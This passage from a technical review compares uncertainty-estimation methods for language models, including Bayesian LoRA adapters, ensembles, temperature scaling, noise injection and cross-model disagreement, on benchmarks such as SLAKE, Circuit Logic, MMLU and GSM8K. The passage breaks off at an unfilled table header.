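Samplawski and colleagues consider the OpenBookQA test poor because results on MMLU depend mostly on what the model learned in pretraining. They added two other tests. One uses the radiology questions from SLAKE and adds random noise to the test images, with a standard deviation of 1 to 128 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Accuracy fell steeply for every method as the noise increased.

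At the highest noise level, the average entropy of wrong answers remained low under ordinary fine-tuning, indicating high confidence, with or without weight decay. It was much higher under BLoB, ScalaBL, Training-Free Bayesianization and Laplace-LoRA, but temperature scaling was again competitive with these methods.

High entropy on errors is desirable, but a method can achieve it by lowering confidence on every input, as temperature scaling does. A stronger test would check whether entropy rises more for wrong answers than for right ones as the noise increases. Also, much of the extra uncertainty is aleatoric, because heavy noise destroys information in the image.

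The other test, Circuit Logic, separates the two kinds of uncertainty better. A model is given a circuit of logic gates drawn in text characters and has to work out whether its output is true or false. The same circuit can also be written as a formula. If a model is trained on one notation and then tested on the other, the reasoning problem is the same and no information is lost, so any new uncertainty comes from not knowing the notation.

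Samplawski and colleagues report that models generalise well from diagrams to formulas but not from formulas to diagrams. With ordinary fine-tuning, the smallest and largest models they tested (0.6 and 8 billion parameters) lost only one or two points of accuracy when trained on diagrams and tested on formulas. But the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model, whose results are in the table, fell from 85% to 66% and varied widely between runs.

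| Method | Formulas: accuracy | Formulas: ECE | Formulas: NLL | Diagrams: accuracy | Diagrams: ECE | Diagrams: NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.660 | 0.182 | 0.554 | 0.613 | 0.266 | 0.773 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.660 | 0.179 | 0.557 | 0.613 | 0.293 | 0.848 |
| Ensemble | 0.781 | 0.159 | 0.488 | 0.613 | 0.249 | 0.705 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.658 | 0.183 | 0.557 | 0.613 | 0.238 | 0.703 |
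| BLoB | 0.803 | 0.124 | 0.470 | 0.625 | 0.214 | 0.676 |
| ScalaBL | 0.784 | 0.126 | 0.477 | 0.614 | 0.222 | 0.674 |
| Training-Free Bayesianization | 0.626 | 0.035 | 0.640 | 0.635 | 0.064 | 0.650 |

The "Formulas" columns are for models trained on diagrams, and the "Diagrams" columns are for models trained on formulas. Several methods had an accuracy of 0.613 on diagrams in all four of their runs, which almost certainly means that the model gave the same answer to every diagram, and that this answer was correct 61.3% of the time. The model had not learned to read diagrams at all, yet after ordinary fine-tuning its average confidence was about 88%.

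Temperature scaling made this worse. The model was slightly underconfident on familiar formulas, so the fitted temperature raised its confidence on both the formulas and the diagrams, although its confidence on the diagrams needed to be lower. In the experiments of Jin and colleagues, a correction fitted on familiar questions also shifted confidence in the wrong direction.

The Bayesian methods did better, but only about as well as a constant prediction. Assigning a probability of 61.3% to the more common answer every time would give an NLL of 0.667, which BLoB and ScalaBL nearly matched and Training-Free Bayesianization slightly beat. Training-Free Bayesianization also had by far the lowest ECE in both directions. However, its ECE on familiar questions was about 0.09, the highest of all the methods, so part of its advantage probably comes from being less confident in general.

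BLoB and ScalaBL also answered many more formulas correctly than ordinary fine-tuning, which temperature scaling cannot do. But this depended on the model. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, BLoB's accuracy on formulas was 66%, compared with 78% for ordinary fine-tuning. On the 8-billion-parameter model, BLoB had the best accuracy on diagrams (74% compared with 65%), but its ECE was higher (0.145 compared with 0.108).

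### Whether uncertainty still ranks the errors

For a doctor deciding which answers to check, the error AUROC on unfamiliar inputs matters most, but none of these comparisons reports it. NLL gives some indirect evidence. On the MMLU physics questions, the 8-billion-parameter model with temperature scaling was right 57.3% of the time. If it had given its first choice a probability of 57.3% on every question and divided the rest evenly among the other options, its NLL would have been 1.15. Its NLL was 0.965, so it must have either been more confident when it was right or given the correct answer a good share of the probability when it was wrong.

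The ordinary fine-tuned model already had that useful variation, since temperature scaling only rescales its scores. The Bayesian methods did not achieve a lower NLL on physics, so this test provides no evidence that they ranked errors better. They may still have done so, because NLL also reflects calibration and accuracy and ignores disagreement. A direct test would use AUROC to compare how well disagreement and averaged confidence predict errors on the same shifted questions.

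### Detecting unfamiliar questions

Wang and colleagues tested whether their ensembles of five adapters on LLaMA-13b could detect unfamiliar questions. They trained on CommonsenseQA and tested on MMLU, and also trained on one part of MMLU and tested on another. They used the probability of the most likely answer as the uncertainty score, with a lower probability marking a question as unfamiliar. When they trained and tested on different parts of MMLU, the detection AUROC was around 0.5 or lower for every method, with or without an ensemble.

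They suspect that models can't detect unfamiliar questions when fine-tuning generalises to those questions, and point out that accuracy on them rose throughout training. This is plausible, since learning to answer social science questions in the right format also helps with science questions in the same format. Similarly, AUROC can fall below 0.5 if the unfamiliar questions are easier for the model than the familiar ones.

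But generalisation explains only why the model was no less certain, which is harmless only if its confidence is also calibrated. LLaMA-13b was badly overconfident even on the parts of MMLU it had trained on. When the model was fine-tuned on CommonsenseQA and tested on MMLU, fine-tuning damaged its existing ability to answer the questions, and averaging the adapters did not prevent this. Ensembles did improve NLL and ECE across the shifted tests, so they helped with calibration even though they failed at detection in the same experiments.

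In *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, Li (2025) obtained better detection results with a different kind of model. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Li used IBM's 3-billion-parameter Granite 3.1, which picks 8 of 40 experts in each layer. Li fine-tuned it on OpenBookQA, then made the choice of experts random in the layers whose routers were most sensitive to noise.

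The most successful version adds a small network that reads each token and outputs a Gaussian distribution over the experts' scores, including the correlations between them. The router draws many samples of the scores, averages the resulting probabilities and picks the top eight experts. Other versions draw the scores independently, apply dropout to the router's weights, or learn a separate temperature for each token. Small random changes to a router's input altered its choices much less with the full Gaussian version, and the overlap between the experts chosen before and after the change, as a share of all chosen, rose from 0.65 to 0.90.

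The table gives the detection AUROC, using the entropy of the model's final prediction as the score.

| Router | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU law | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.611 | 0.687 | 0.783 | 0.762 |
| Dropout | 0.611 | 0.697 | 0.802 | 0.793 |
| Gaussian, independent scores | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.833 | 0.844 |
| Gaussian, correlated scores | 0.613 | 0.713 | 0.843 | 0.853 |
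| Learned temperature | 0.603 | 0.692 | 0.805 | 0.812 |

On ARC-Easy, the Bayesian routers made no real difference, as one would expect if the model generalises to those questions. The best router raised the AUROC by 0.06 on law and 0.09 on medicine. This is more informative than an improvement in ECE, because a uniform reduction in confidence would hardly change the AUROC.

Part of the detection score probably reflects how difficult the medical questions are rather than how unfamiliar. When Li fine-tuned the ordinary model on those questions, it answered only 55% correctly, compared with 75% for OpenBookQA, so a model would be less certain about the medical questions even after training on them. The score is also the entropy of a single final prediction, because the samples differ only inside the router, which combines them before the experts run. The test therefore did not measure disagreement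 between predictions.

### Rare inputs

A little-known fact, a question in a minority dialect or an uncommon diagnosis can be rare without coming from a new dataset. The tests above don't measure how well uncertainty estimates work on such inputs, because their results aren't broken down by rarity. Poor calibration on rare inputs has little effect on an average score. Suppose 2% of the hospital's scans show uncommon diagnoses, and the model is 95% confident about these but right only 30% of the time. If it is perfectly calibrated on the other 98%, its overall ECE is at most 0.013, lower than almost any figure in the benchmark tables.

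Existing test sets are also too small to show this by chance. The SLAKE test set has 358 questions, so a finding that appears in 2% of them would appear in about seven. Estimating an accuracy of 30% on such a finding to within five percentage points takes roughly 320 questions about it. A random sample would need about 16,000 questions to include that many, so researchers would have to collect the rare cases deliberately.

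A proper test would measure rarity in the fine-tuning data separately from rarity in the pretraining text. A diagnosis missing from the hospital's own data but common in medical literature may cause no difficulty. A diagnosis that pretraining covered badly is more dangerous, because all members of a LoRA ensemble, and all samples from a Bayesian adapter, share the same gap.

The test would also have to separate rarity from difficulty and ambiguity. For dialects, researchers could ask the same question in a standard and a minority dialect, much as Circuit Logic presents the same problem in different notation. For diagnoses, they could use only scans on which experts agree, so that little of the uncertainty is aleatoric. For each level of rarity, they would report accuracy, NLL and error AUROC, and compare disagreement among model predictions with the confidence of a single temperature-scaled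 model.

Researchers could test the epistemic part directly by adding labelled examples of one rare kind of question to the fine-tuning data and training again. If disagreement measures missing knowledge that fine-tuning can supply, it should start high on the kinds of question where accuracy improves most, and fall as accuracy improves.

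## Tests on generated text

In all the tests described so far, the model chooses between a few options, such as yes and no or the letters A to D. When it answers in its own words, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ possible answers of 20 tokens, so researchers have to estimate uncertainty from one answer or a handful of samples. Their results suggest that adding noise to a model's weights helps somewhat in detecting wrong answers, and that comparing different models helps more. Neither result comes from an ensemble or posterior fitted to fine-tuning data.

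### Why free answers are harder to score

The hospital's model might write "The left lung contains fluid" or "There is fluid on the left". These are different sequences of tokens with the same meaning, so splitting probability between them doesn't indicate uncertainty about the scan. Small uncertainties also build up over a long text. If the most likely token has a 99% probability at each of 100 steps, the model will produce that exact text only 37% of the time, even if every alternative is a synonym.

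Each token also becomes part of the input for later tokens. A model might assign "left" and "right" a probability of 50% each, but once it has written "left", it will usually go on to describe the left lung with high confidence. Its uncertainty about the diagnosis then appears only in the probabilities for that one word.

### Two ways to compute disagreement

Mutual information carries over to text, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes an ensemble method by Malinin and Gales that uses it. In the token-by-token version, every member predicts each token of one fixed answer, given the text before it. The disagreement at position $t$, and its sum over an answer of $T$ tokens, are

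$$I_t = H(\bar p_t) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_{m,t}), \qquad U = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I_t$$

The alternative is to sample whole answers, group them by meaning, and compare how often each member gives each meaning. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual grouping procedure, in which a separate model puts two answers in the same group if it finds that each implies the other.

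Suppose a doctor asks two ensemble members which lung contains fluid. In the first case, both say it is the left lung, but one writes "The left lung" 90% of the time and "Left lung" 10% of the time, while the other does the reverse. In the second case, both begin with "The", but one continues with "left" 90% of the time and "right" 10% of the time, while the other does the reverse. The table gives the members' disagreement in each case, in bits.

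| Difference between the members | First token | Second token | Sum over tokens | By meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording only | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Which lung | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The token-by-token sum can't distinguish the two cases, although only the second matters to the doctor. The sum can also count one difference many times. If two members prefer different spellings at 100 places in a long report, and each gives its preferred spelling 90% probability and the other 10%, the sum is 53 bits. But learning which of the two members wrote the report gives at most 1 bit, so the mutual information for the whole report can't exceed 1 bit. The sum exceeds this limit because it is calculated as if the weights were drawn again for every token.

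Dividing by the length, in contrast, dilutes disagreement that is confined to a few tokens. A single disagreement of 0.53 bits in a 200-token answer averages out to 0.003 bits per token. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), which uses a LoRA ensemble, therefore averages only the 7% of tokens with the highest disagreement.

Grouping answers by meaning avoids these problems but needs more samples. If two of three sampled answers give 3 and one gives 4, the entropy of the answers is 0.92 bits. When all the answers come from one model, this entropy is called semantic entropy, and it measures that model's total uncertainty. To isolate the disagreement between ensemble members, researchers must sample several answers from each member and subtract the members' average entropy from the entropy of the pooled answers.

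### Noisy weights and mathematical reasoning

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TokUR*, apply the token-by-token method to mathematical reasoning without any training. They take a model's query and key matrices, find the eight strongest output directions of each by singular value decomposition, and add noise along them:

$$W = W_0 + U'\epsilon^\top$$

The columns of $U'$ are the eight directions, and each entry of $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The original model generates the solution. Two noisy versions of the model then predict each token of that solution, and TokUR sums the disagreement between their predictions over the tokens.

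The tests used two Llama and two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K (grade-school maths), MATH500 (competition maths) and DeepScaleR (harder problems). With Llama 3.1 8B on MATH500, disagreement ranked wrong solutions above right ones with an AUROC of 0.829. The best baseline in the main comparison scored 0.764. It was Self-Certainty, which measures how far each token's probabilities are from uniform.

Much of this lead comes from the length of the solutions. TokUR sums over tokens, while the main baselines average over them, so its score tends to be higher for longer solutions, which are more often wrong. The table shows the size of this effect in AUROCs for Llama 3.2 1B, from a further experiment by Zhang, Shi and colleagues.

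| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, summed | 0.797 | 0.718 | 0.829 |
| Mean entropy of the noisy versions, summed | 0.806 | 0.750 | 0.835 |
| Log-probability without noise, summed | 0.794 | 0.737 | 0.826 |
| Length of the solution alone | 0.763 | 0.657 | 0.787 |
| Disagreement, averaged | 0.616 | 0.660 | 0.621 |
| Log-probability without noise, averaged | 0.554 | 0.690 | 0.538 |
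| Self-Certainty, averaged | 0.712 | 0.734 | 0.719 |

Summing the ordinary model's log-probabilities, without any noise, works almost as well as disagreement on two datasets and better on GSM8K. Solution length alone achieves most of the same performance. Mean entropy, which represents aleatoric uncertainty, does slightly better than disagreement when both are summed. When all the scores are averaged instead, disagreement beats log-probability on two datasets but does worse than Self-Certainty on all three.

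TokUR did better at choosing between solutions. Zhang, Shi and colleagues sampled 16 solutions per problem, kept the best-scoring tenth, and averaged the scores over tokens so that length mattered less. With the 1-billion-parameter model, choosing by disagreement gave 50.4% accuracy on GSM8K and 28.3% on MATH500, compared with 47.1% and 26.4% when choosing by log-probability.

The result on factual writing was worse. Qwen2.5-3B wrote passages containing many separate factual claims, and the researchers kept the half with the lowest uncertainty. Factual precision was 52% across all the passages, 45% in the half kept when ranking by disagreement, and 62% in the half kept when ranking by mean entropy. This is a poor result for disagreement, which is meant to identify missing knowledge, but it comes from only one test of one model.

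None of these tests compares TokUR with ordinary repeated sampling. The semantic-entropy baseline used repeated attempts to verify the same solution instead of newly sampled solutions.

### Adding noise to repeated sampling

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*. They sampled ten answers to each question at a temperature of 0.5 and used the entropy of the final answers to detect wrong ones. They then repeated this with the same number of samples, but added random numbers between 0 and a chosen maximum to the activations in roughly the top third of the layers. This noise stayed the same throughout an answer and changed between answers, so each answer came from a slightly different model. Adding it caused no noticeable delay.

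The table gives the AUROC without and with noise. The answers are facts in free text for TriviaQA, multiple-choice options for CommonsenseQA, and numbers at the end of a written solution for GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K | With noise | CommonsenseQA | With noise | TriviaQA | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.514 | 0.571 | 0.590 | 0.617 | 0.687 | 0.694 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.765 | 0.827 | 0.707 | 0.728 | 0.774 | 0.785 |
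| Phi-3 mini | 0.659 | 0.725 | 0.751 | 0.766 | 0.820 | 0.820 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.759 | 0.785 | 0.765 | 0.796 | 0.759 | 0.778 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.706 | 0.716 | 0.740 | 0.751 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.772 | 0.793 | 0.676 | 0.691 | 0.734 | 0.751 |

Adding noise therefore improves on repeated sampling alone, by 0.02 to 0.07 on GSM8K and by at most 0.02 on TriviaQA. Liu and colleagues suggest that the effects of noise accumulate over a chain of reasoning. TriviaQA depends most on knowing facts, so its small gains suggest that noise is better at exposing fragile reasoning than missing knowledge.

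The comparison also favours noise somewhat, because the researchers tuned the noise level on validation data for each model and dataset but kept the temperature at 0.5. When they used one relative noise level for Llama 3.2 3B across all three datasets, the gain on GSM8K fell from 0.062 to 0.034.

Tuning the temperature can improve the baseline too. Lamb and colleagues fitted a single temperature for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which improved both the calibration of answers grouped by meaning and the detection of wrong answers. Temperature can also change how generated answers rank by confidence, which it can't do for yes/no questions. Suppose one answer has a probability of 90% from a single two-way choice, and another has 90.4% from ten two-way choices at 99% each. At a temperature of 2, the first falls to 75% and the second to 38%.

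But temperature doesn't seem to explain the whole benefit of noise. With Llama 2 7B on GSM8K, Liu and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.0 no longer helped, while adding noise at 0.8 still helped.

### What the noise measures

TokUR and noise injection both perturb a finished model without estimating a posterior from fine-tuning data. As with Monte Carlo dropout, the size of the noise doesn't depend on how much the model has learned. TokUR's reported uncertainty rises with the chosen noise level, and rises sharply once that level exceeds 0.2.

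The Laplace approximation combines $J$, the sensitivity of a score to the weights, with $\Sigma$, the uncertainty about the weights that remains after training. For small perturbations, the noise methods replace $\Sigma$ with equal noise in a chosen set of directions, so they measure only sensitivity in those directions. An answer may be sensitive to noise because the model never learned the fact, or because it justifiably gives two answers almost the same probability.

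Liu and colleagues describe sampling for this purpose as a kind of "sensitivity analysis". This can help find errors, but it is weak support for calling the result epistemic uncertainty. Zhang, Shi and colleagues found that a higher sampling temperature raised the mean entropy of the noisy versions but hardly affected their disagreement. The two scores therefore respond to different things, but this doesn't link disagreement to missing knowledge.

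### Fine-tuned adapters on free text

Zhang, Shi and colleagues point out that researchers have tested LoRA ensembles and Bayesian adapters mostly on multiple-choice questions. The studies that apply these methods to free text simplify the problem in ways that limit what we can infer from model disagreement.

*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* includes an ensemble of five adapters and two versions of the Laplace approximation as baselines, alongside semantic entropy. It calculates the ensemble's disagreement from only the first token of the answer. If all five adapters begin with "The", this score is close to zero even if some continue with "left lung" and others with "right lung". For the Laplace versions, it estimates the curvature from 200 training examples and draws 20 sets of weights.

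*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* estimates epistemic uncertainty from complete answers. Each of five adapters writes one answer, always choosing the most likely token, and the estimate is the entropy over the answers' meanings. This removes the randomness of sampling but can turn a tiny difference in probability into complete disagreement. Suppose two members must answer "left" or "right", and one gives "left" 51% while the other gives it 49%. The mutual information between the answer and the choice of member is only about 0.0003 bits, but the two members write opposite answers, so the entropy is 1 bit.

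To test whether using several adapters improves on repeated sampling from one, researchers would need to compare several answers from each adapter with the same total number of answers from a single adapter. The noise-injection study made this comparison for perturbed models, but its result may not apply to adapters trained on a small dataset.

### Disagreement between different models

Repeated sampling fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, address this by also asking models from other companies. They measure how similar two answers are in meaning on a scale where 1 means identical. If $s_{\text{self}}$ is the average similarity among one model's own answers and $s_{\text{cross}}$ is their average similarity to the answers of all the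 models in the group, then

$$\text{aleatoric} = 1 - s_{\text{self}}, \qquad \text{epistemic} = s_{\text{self}} - s_{\text{cross}}, \qquad \text{total} = 1 - s_{\text{cross}}$$

For example, if a model's answers have a similarity of 0.95 to each other but only 0.60 to the group's answers, its aleatoric score is 0.05 and its epistemic score is 0.35.

One study tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, and compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of the five. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers on six of the tasks, averaged over the five models.

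| Task | One model (aleatoric) | Epistemic score alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.582 | 0.654 | 0.733 |
| CoQA (conversations about a passage) | 0.659 | 0.774 | 0.800 |
| TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.600 | 0.817 |
| XSum (summaries) | 0.603 | 0.527 | 0.707 |
| GSM8K | 0.617 | 0.529 | 0.651 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.533 | 0.541 | 0.557 |

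The total score did better than repeated sampling on all ten tasks, but the epistemic score alone often did worse. The epistemic score is mainly useful for the cases that repeated sampling misses. Among the 5% of answers for which a model's own samples agreed most, wrong answers had significantly higher epistemic scores than right ones.

Drawing more answers from a single model did not match the ensemble's performance. On TriviaQA, going from five to 20 answers raised the average AUROC only from 0.74 to 0.77, while one answer from each of five models gave 0.89. The size of the ensemble's advantage is uncertain, because the main comparison on the same task found a smaller one, 0.82 against 0.77, and each task had only 100 questions. On CoQA, each model got between three and seven questions wrong, too few for a precise AUROC.

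Using five models takes more time or more hardware. On TriviaQA, ten answers from one model took 244 seconds on a single processor. Two answers from each of five models took 392 seconds, because the processor had to load each model in turn. With five processors running at once, they took about 78 seconds.

Hamidieh and colleagues also replaced the other companies' models with noisy copies of the model under test. The copies sometimes improved detection, but less overall than different models did. This would be expected if many confident errors come from pretraining, which the copies share. Adapters trained on the same base model also share its pretraining.

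Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, found smaller gains against a stricter baseline. They formed teams from a pool of 15 models and compared the entropy of a team's answers with the entropy of the same number of answers, about 40, from a single member. Across 586 teams of strong, well-matched models, the team's AUROC was on average 5.6% higher than its median member's and 1.8% higher than its best member's. Teams also often cost less to run, because some answers came from cheaper models.

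The advantage over the best member became more reliable as the models got stronger. Till and colleagues suggest that strong models repeat the same wrong answer more often because their guesses are more plausible and less random than those of weak models. If so, repeated sampling from one model could become less useful for finding errors as models improve.

Disagreement between companies' models is also an imperfect measure of epistemic uncertainty. Hamidieh and colleagues assume that the models' average matches the true distribution of answers, which fails if the models share a mistake or some are worse than others. The assumption is especially doubtful for a fine-tuned model. If the hospital compared its model with four general ones, the general models might disagree with it because they had never trained on its scans. Fine-tuning all five on the same data would make the comparison fairer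 and, unlike a LoRA ensemble, would also vary the pretraining. However, this requires five base models, and neither study fine-tuned its models.

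## Comparing the estimates with a known or better answer

Tests that score answers as right or wrong mix epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty, because a model can get an ambiguous question wrong even when it isn't missing any knowledge. A few studies avoid this by using labels with known probabilities, or by treating a much stronger model's predictions as the truth. They find that disagreement between models tracks missing knowledge to some extent, but that disagreement between models with the same pretraining reveals little of it.

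### Reward models with known label probabilities

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, ran the first such test on fine-tuned language models. They trained reward models to judge short summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. Each one started as a copy of the same pretrained model with 417 million parameters. They replaced its last layer with a randomly initialised one that outputs a single score $R$, then fine-tuned all the weights on comparisons in which a person had chosen the better of two summaries. The model's probability that a person prefers summary $a$ to summary $b$ is

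$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(a) - R(b))}}$$

so a lead of 0.8 in the score means a probability of 69%. The ensemble's members differed in their last layers and in their data. Each member gave every comparison a weight of 2 or 0 with equal chance, so it learned from only about half of them.

Gleave and Irving first tested the ensemble in active learning. They used it to select 4,096 comparisons from a pool of about 93,000, each time taking the best of 16 random candidates according to one of three rules. The rules picked the comparison on which the members' probabilities varied most, the one to which a randomly picked member gave the highest reward, or the one with a probability closest to 50%. Over five runs, none of the rules gave significantly better accuracy than choosing at random.

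Choosing comparisons with predicted probabilities near 50% probably failed because human choices are close to random on many comparisons. Even after training on the full dataset, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with the human choice only 62% of the time. Selecting by disagreement is supposed to avoid those comparisons, so its failure could mean that the estimates were poor, that the selection rule was poor, or that all the comparisons were about equally informative.

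To test the estimates on their own, Gleave and Irving built a dataset with known probabilities:

1. They trained a reward model, the oracle, on the full set of human comparisons.
2. They discarded the human labels and drew new ones at random from the oracle's probabilities, which are therefore the true probabilities for the new labels.
3. They trained ensembles on part of the relabelled data.
4. For each test comparison, they measured the divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's, and the variance of the members' probabilities.
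5. They calculated the rank correlation between this error and the variance.

For example, if the oracle gives a summary a probability of 70% and the ensemble gives it 55%, the error is about 0.05 nats, whichever label was randomly drawn.

The correlation was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42 members, which is about 13% of the variance. The correlation was slightly higher for larger models, and training each member on different data made no significant difference. But the ensemble's total confidence was well calibrated against the human labels.

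The figure of 13% somewhat overstates the failure, because very uncertain predictions are sometimes almost right by luck, so even a perfect estimate can't reach a correlation of 1. Suppose an ensemble gave the exact variance of its error on every comparison, the errors were Gaussian, and the variances had a lognormal distribution with about two thirds of them within a factor of 2.7 of the median. The rank correlation between variance and squared error would be only about 0.45. If the variances differed less between comparisons, the correlation would be even lower. But the active-learning result suggests that the estimates were not good enough to be useful.

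Gleave and Irving suggest that ensembles of thousands of models might be sufficient, since the correlation rose with the number of members. This seems optimistic, because some of the early improvement probably came from reducing noise in the variance estimates. A variance calculated from three Gaussian predictions has a standard error as large as the variance itself. With 42 members the standard error has already fallen to about 22% of the variance, and adding more members can't correct an error they all share.

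They attribute this to the members being too similar, since all came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning works with few labels because it changes the pretrained model little, but this also keeps the members similar to each other. They therefore propose pretraining several models, perhaps smaller ones. Later work on reward models is consistent with this explanation. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) attributes unsatisfactory uncertainty estimates from LoRA ensembles to a lack of diversity, and *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that separately pretrained members are more diverse, though they still share many errors.

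An image experiment suggests that active learning can work when the uncertainty estimates are accurate. In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained generative models that assign an exact probability to any image of a given class. They used images generated by these models as their dataset, so Bayes' rule gave the true class probabilities. For the same number of labels, choosing images by their true epistemic uncertainty raised accuracy 1.6 times as much as choosing those with the highest predictive entropy. No practical method has access to the true probabilities, and active learning may have less to gain on summaries than on images. But the result makes it more plausible that Gleave and Irving's problem was the quality of their estimates.

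### Measuring the error of separately pretrained models

Gleave and Irving did not test their explanation. Doing so requires several separately pretrained models. In 2026, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared 72 ensembles of public models, the largest with 671 billion parameters per member. They also trained a family of small models that predict text one byte (roughly one character) at a time. Their main test text was 96 passages from web pages collected in August 2026, which limits the overlap with the models' training data.

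The main public ensembles consist of base models without task-specific fine-tuning. This makes the results less relevant to fine-tuned models, but it allows a cleaner measurement of missing knowledge. Calibration error, which can make up much of a fine-tuned model's reducible loss, seems to be small in these base models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried several corrections that used only the models' own predictions, and these reduced the loss by less than 0.34% across 45 public models. The base models' reducible loss is therefore probably almost all due to missing knowledge.

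Measuring reducible loss also requires the lowest loss any predictor could reach, which is unknown for natural text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated this floor by assuming that the errors shrink as power laws of model size and finding the floor at which those laws fit best. They got 0.317 nats per byte, with a plausible range from 0.260 to 0.334. The upper end is the loss of the best model they tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, since the floor can't be higher than a loss some model has already reached.

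They then split the members' reducible loss into the visible spread and the invisible error of the pool. For a model with $N$ parameters, they fitted

$$\text{spread} \propto N^{-\gamma}, \qquad \text{invisible error} \propto N^{-\alpha}$$

The table gives the exponents at the best-fitting floor. A larger exponent means the quantity falls faster as models grow. The two DataDecide rows are for models trained on different collections of text.

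| Family | Models per ensemble | Sizes fitted | Spread exponent $\gamma$ | Invisible-error exponent $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 8–10 | 70 million to 405 million | 0.200 | 0.285 |
| DataDecide, C4 | 3 | 76 million to 1.3 billion | 0.162 | 0.240 |
| DataDecide, Dolma | 3 | 191 million to 1.3 billion | 0.152 | 0.256 |
| Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 | 2 | 0.5 billion to 15 billion | 0.118 | 0.276 |
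| Delphi | 3 | 447 million to 9.7 billion | 0.200 | 0.326 |
| Byte-level models | 2–3 | 0.9 million to 170 million | 0.082 | 0.170 |

Members of most ensembles differ only in their random seeds. The Qwen pairs combine two generations of models with different training data and methods, so their spread also reflects those differences.

Disagreement shrinks slowly as models get larger. Halving the spread requires a model 32 times larger if the exponent is 0.200, and more than 300 times larger if it is 0.118. The invisible error falls faster than the spread in every family. For the Delphi models, a tenfold increase in size lowers the spread by 37% and the invisible error by 53%, so the visible share of the error grows.

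Kirsch conjectures that ensemble disagreement collapses in large models whether or not their epistemic uncertainty is lower. In these model families, disagreement did fall with size, but the estimated error fell faster. Lower disagreement in a larger model is therefore not in itself evidence that the ensemble is worse at estimating uncertainty.

### How much of the error is visible

Even when its members were pretrained separately, an ensemble revealed only about 5% to 15% of their reducible loss at the sizes measured. The exact share depends on the loss floor. The table shows this for the smallest and largest Delphi models, with losses in nats per byte.

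| | 447 million parameters | 9.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss of the members | 0.665 | 0.446 |
| Spread | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Visible share if the floor is 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| Visible share if the floor is 0.317 | 8.9% | 12.6% |
| Visible share if the floor is 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |

The visible share grows with model size at all three floors, though barely at the lowest. If the floor were below about 0.20, the share would shrink with size in this family. Such a low floor is outside the plausible range, but that range depends on the fitted power laws being correct. The larger Delphi models were also trained on far more text than the smaller ones, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of size.

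These figures include a correction that estimates the spread of a very large ensemble from a small one. For three members, it multiplies the measured spread by 1.5. The correction is exact for the variance of independent samples but approximate here. Without it, the spread for the three largest Delphi models at the highest floor is about 10% of their error, rather than 14.4%.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues project that models with a trillion parameters would have visible shares of 13% to 33% at the best-fitting floor, or 10% to 42% depending on the family and the floor. Most of the error would therefore stay invisible even if the trend continued far beyond the measured sizes. The form of the trend is also uncertain, because a power law for the total reducible loss fits the data about as well as separate laws for its two parts. Combined with the spread law, the power law for the total would eventually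 imply a visible share above 100%, so those two laws can't both hold at every size.

The spread law doesn't depend on the floor. It is also fairly robust to the choice of disagreement measure, since mutual information gave similar exponents. On chess games, chemical formulas, folk tunes and computer-checked proofs, the spread was often higher than on ordinary web text, in some cases several times higher, and it still fell with model size. An estimate of missing knowledge would ideally be higher on specialised text, but nobody knows how much of this material each model had already seen.

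In the byte-level models, disagreement changed little once training exceeded about 25 bytes per parameter. According to the laws fitted to these models, their loss kept falling with more data. Disagreement was therefore a poor guide to how much the models learned from the additional data.

### Whether disagreement locates the error

An ensemble could show a small share of the error and still rank inputs correctly. Testing this requires an estimate of the reducible loss at each point in a text, where a single floor for the whole dataset is no use. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues treated a stronger model's prediction $r$ as the true distribution and calculated the members' average divergence from it:

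$$e(x) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(r(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\, q_s(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)$$

They then fitted a straight line to predict $e(x)$ from either the spread or the entropy of a single model's prediction. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in $e(x)$ that the line explains on new text, for the largest models tested in each public family.

| Family | Size | Stronger model | $R^2$ from spread | $R^2$ from entropy |
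|---|---|---|---|---|
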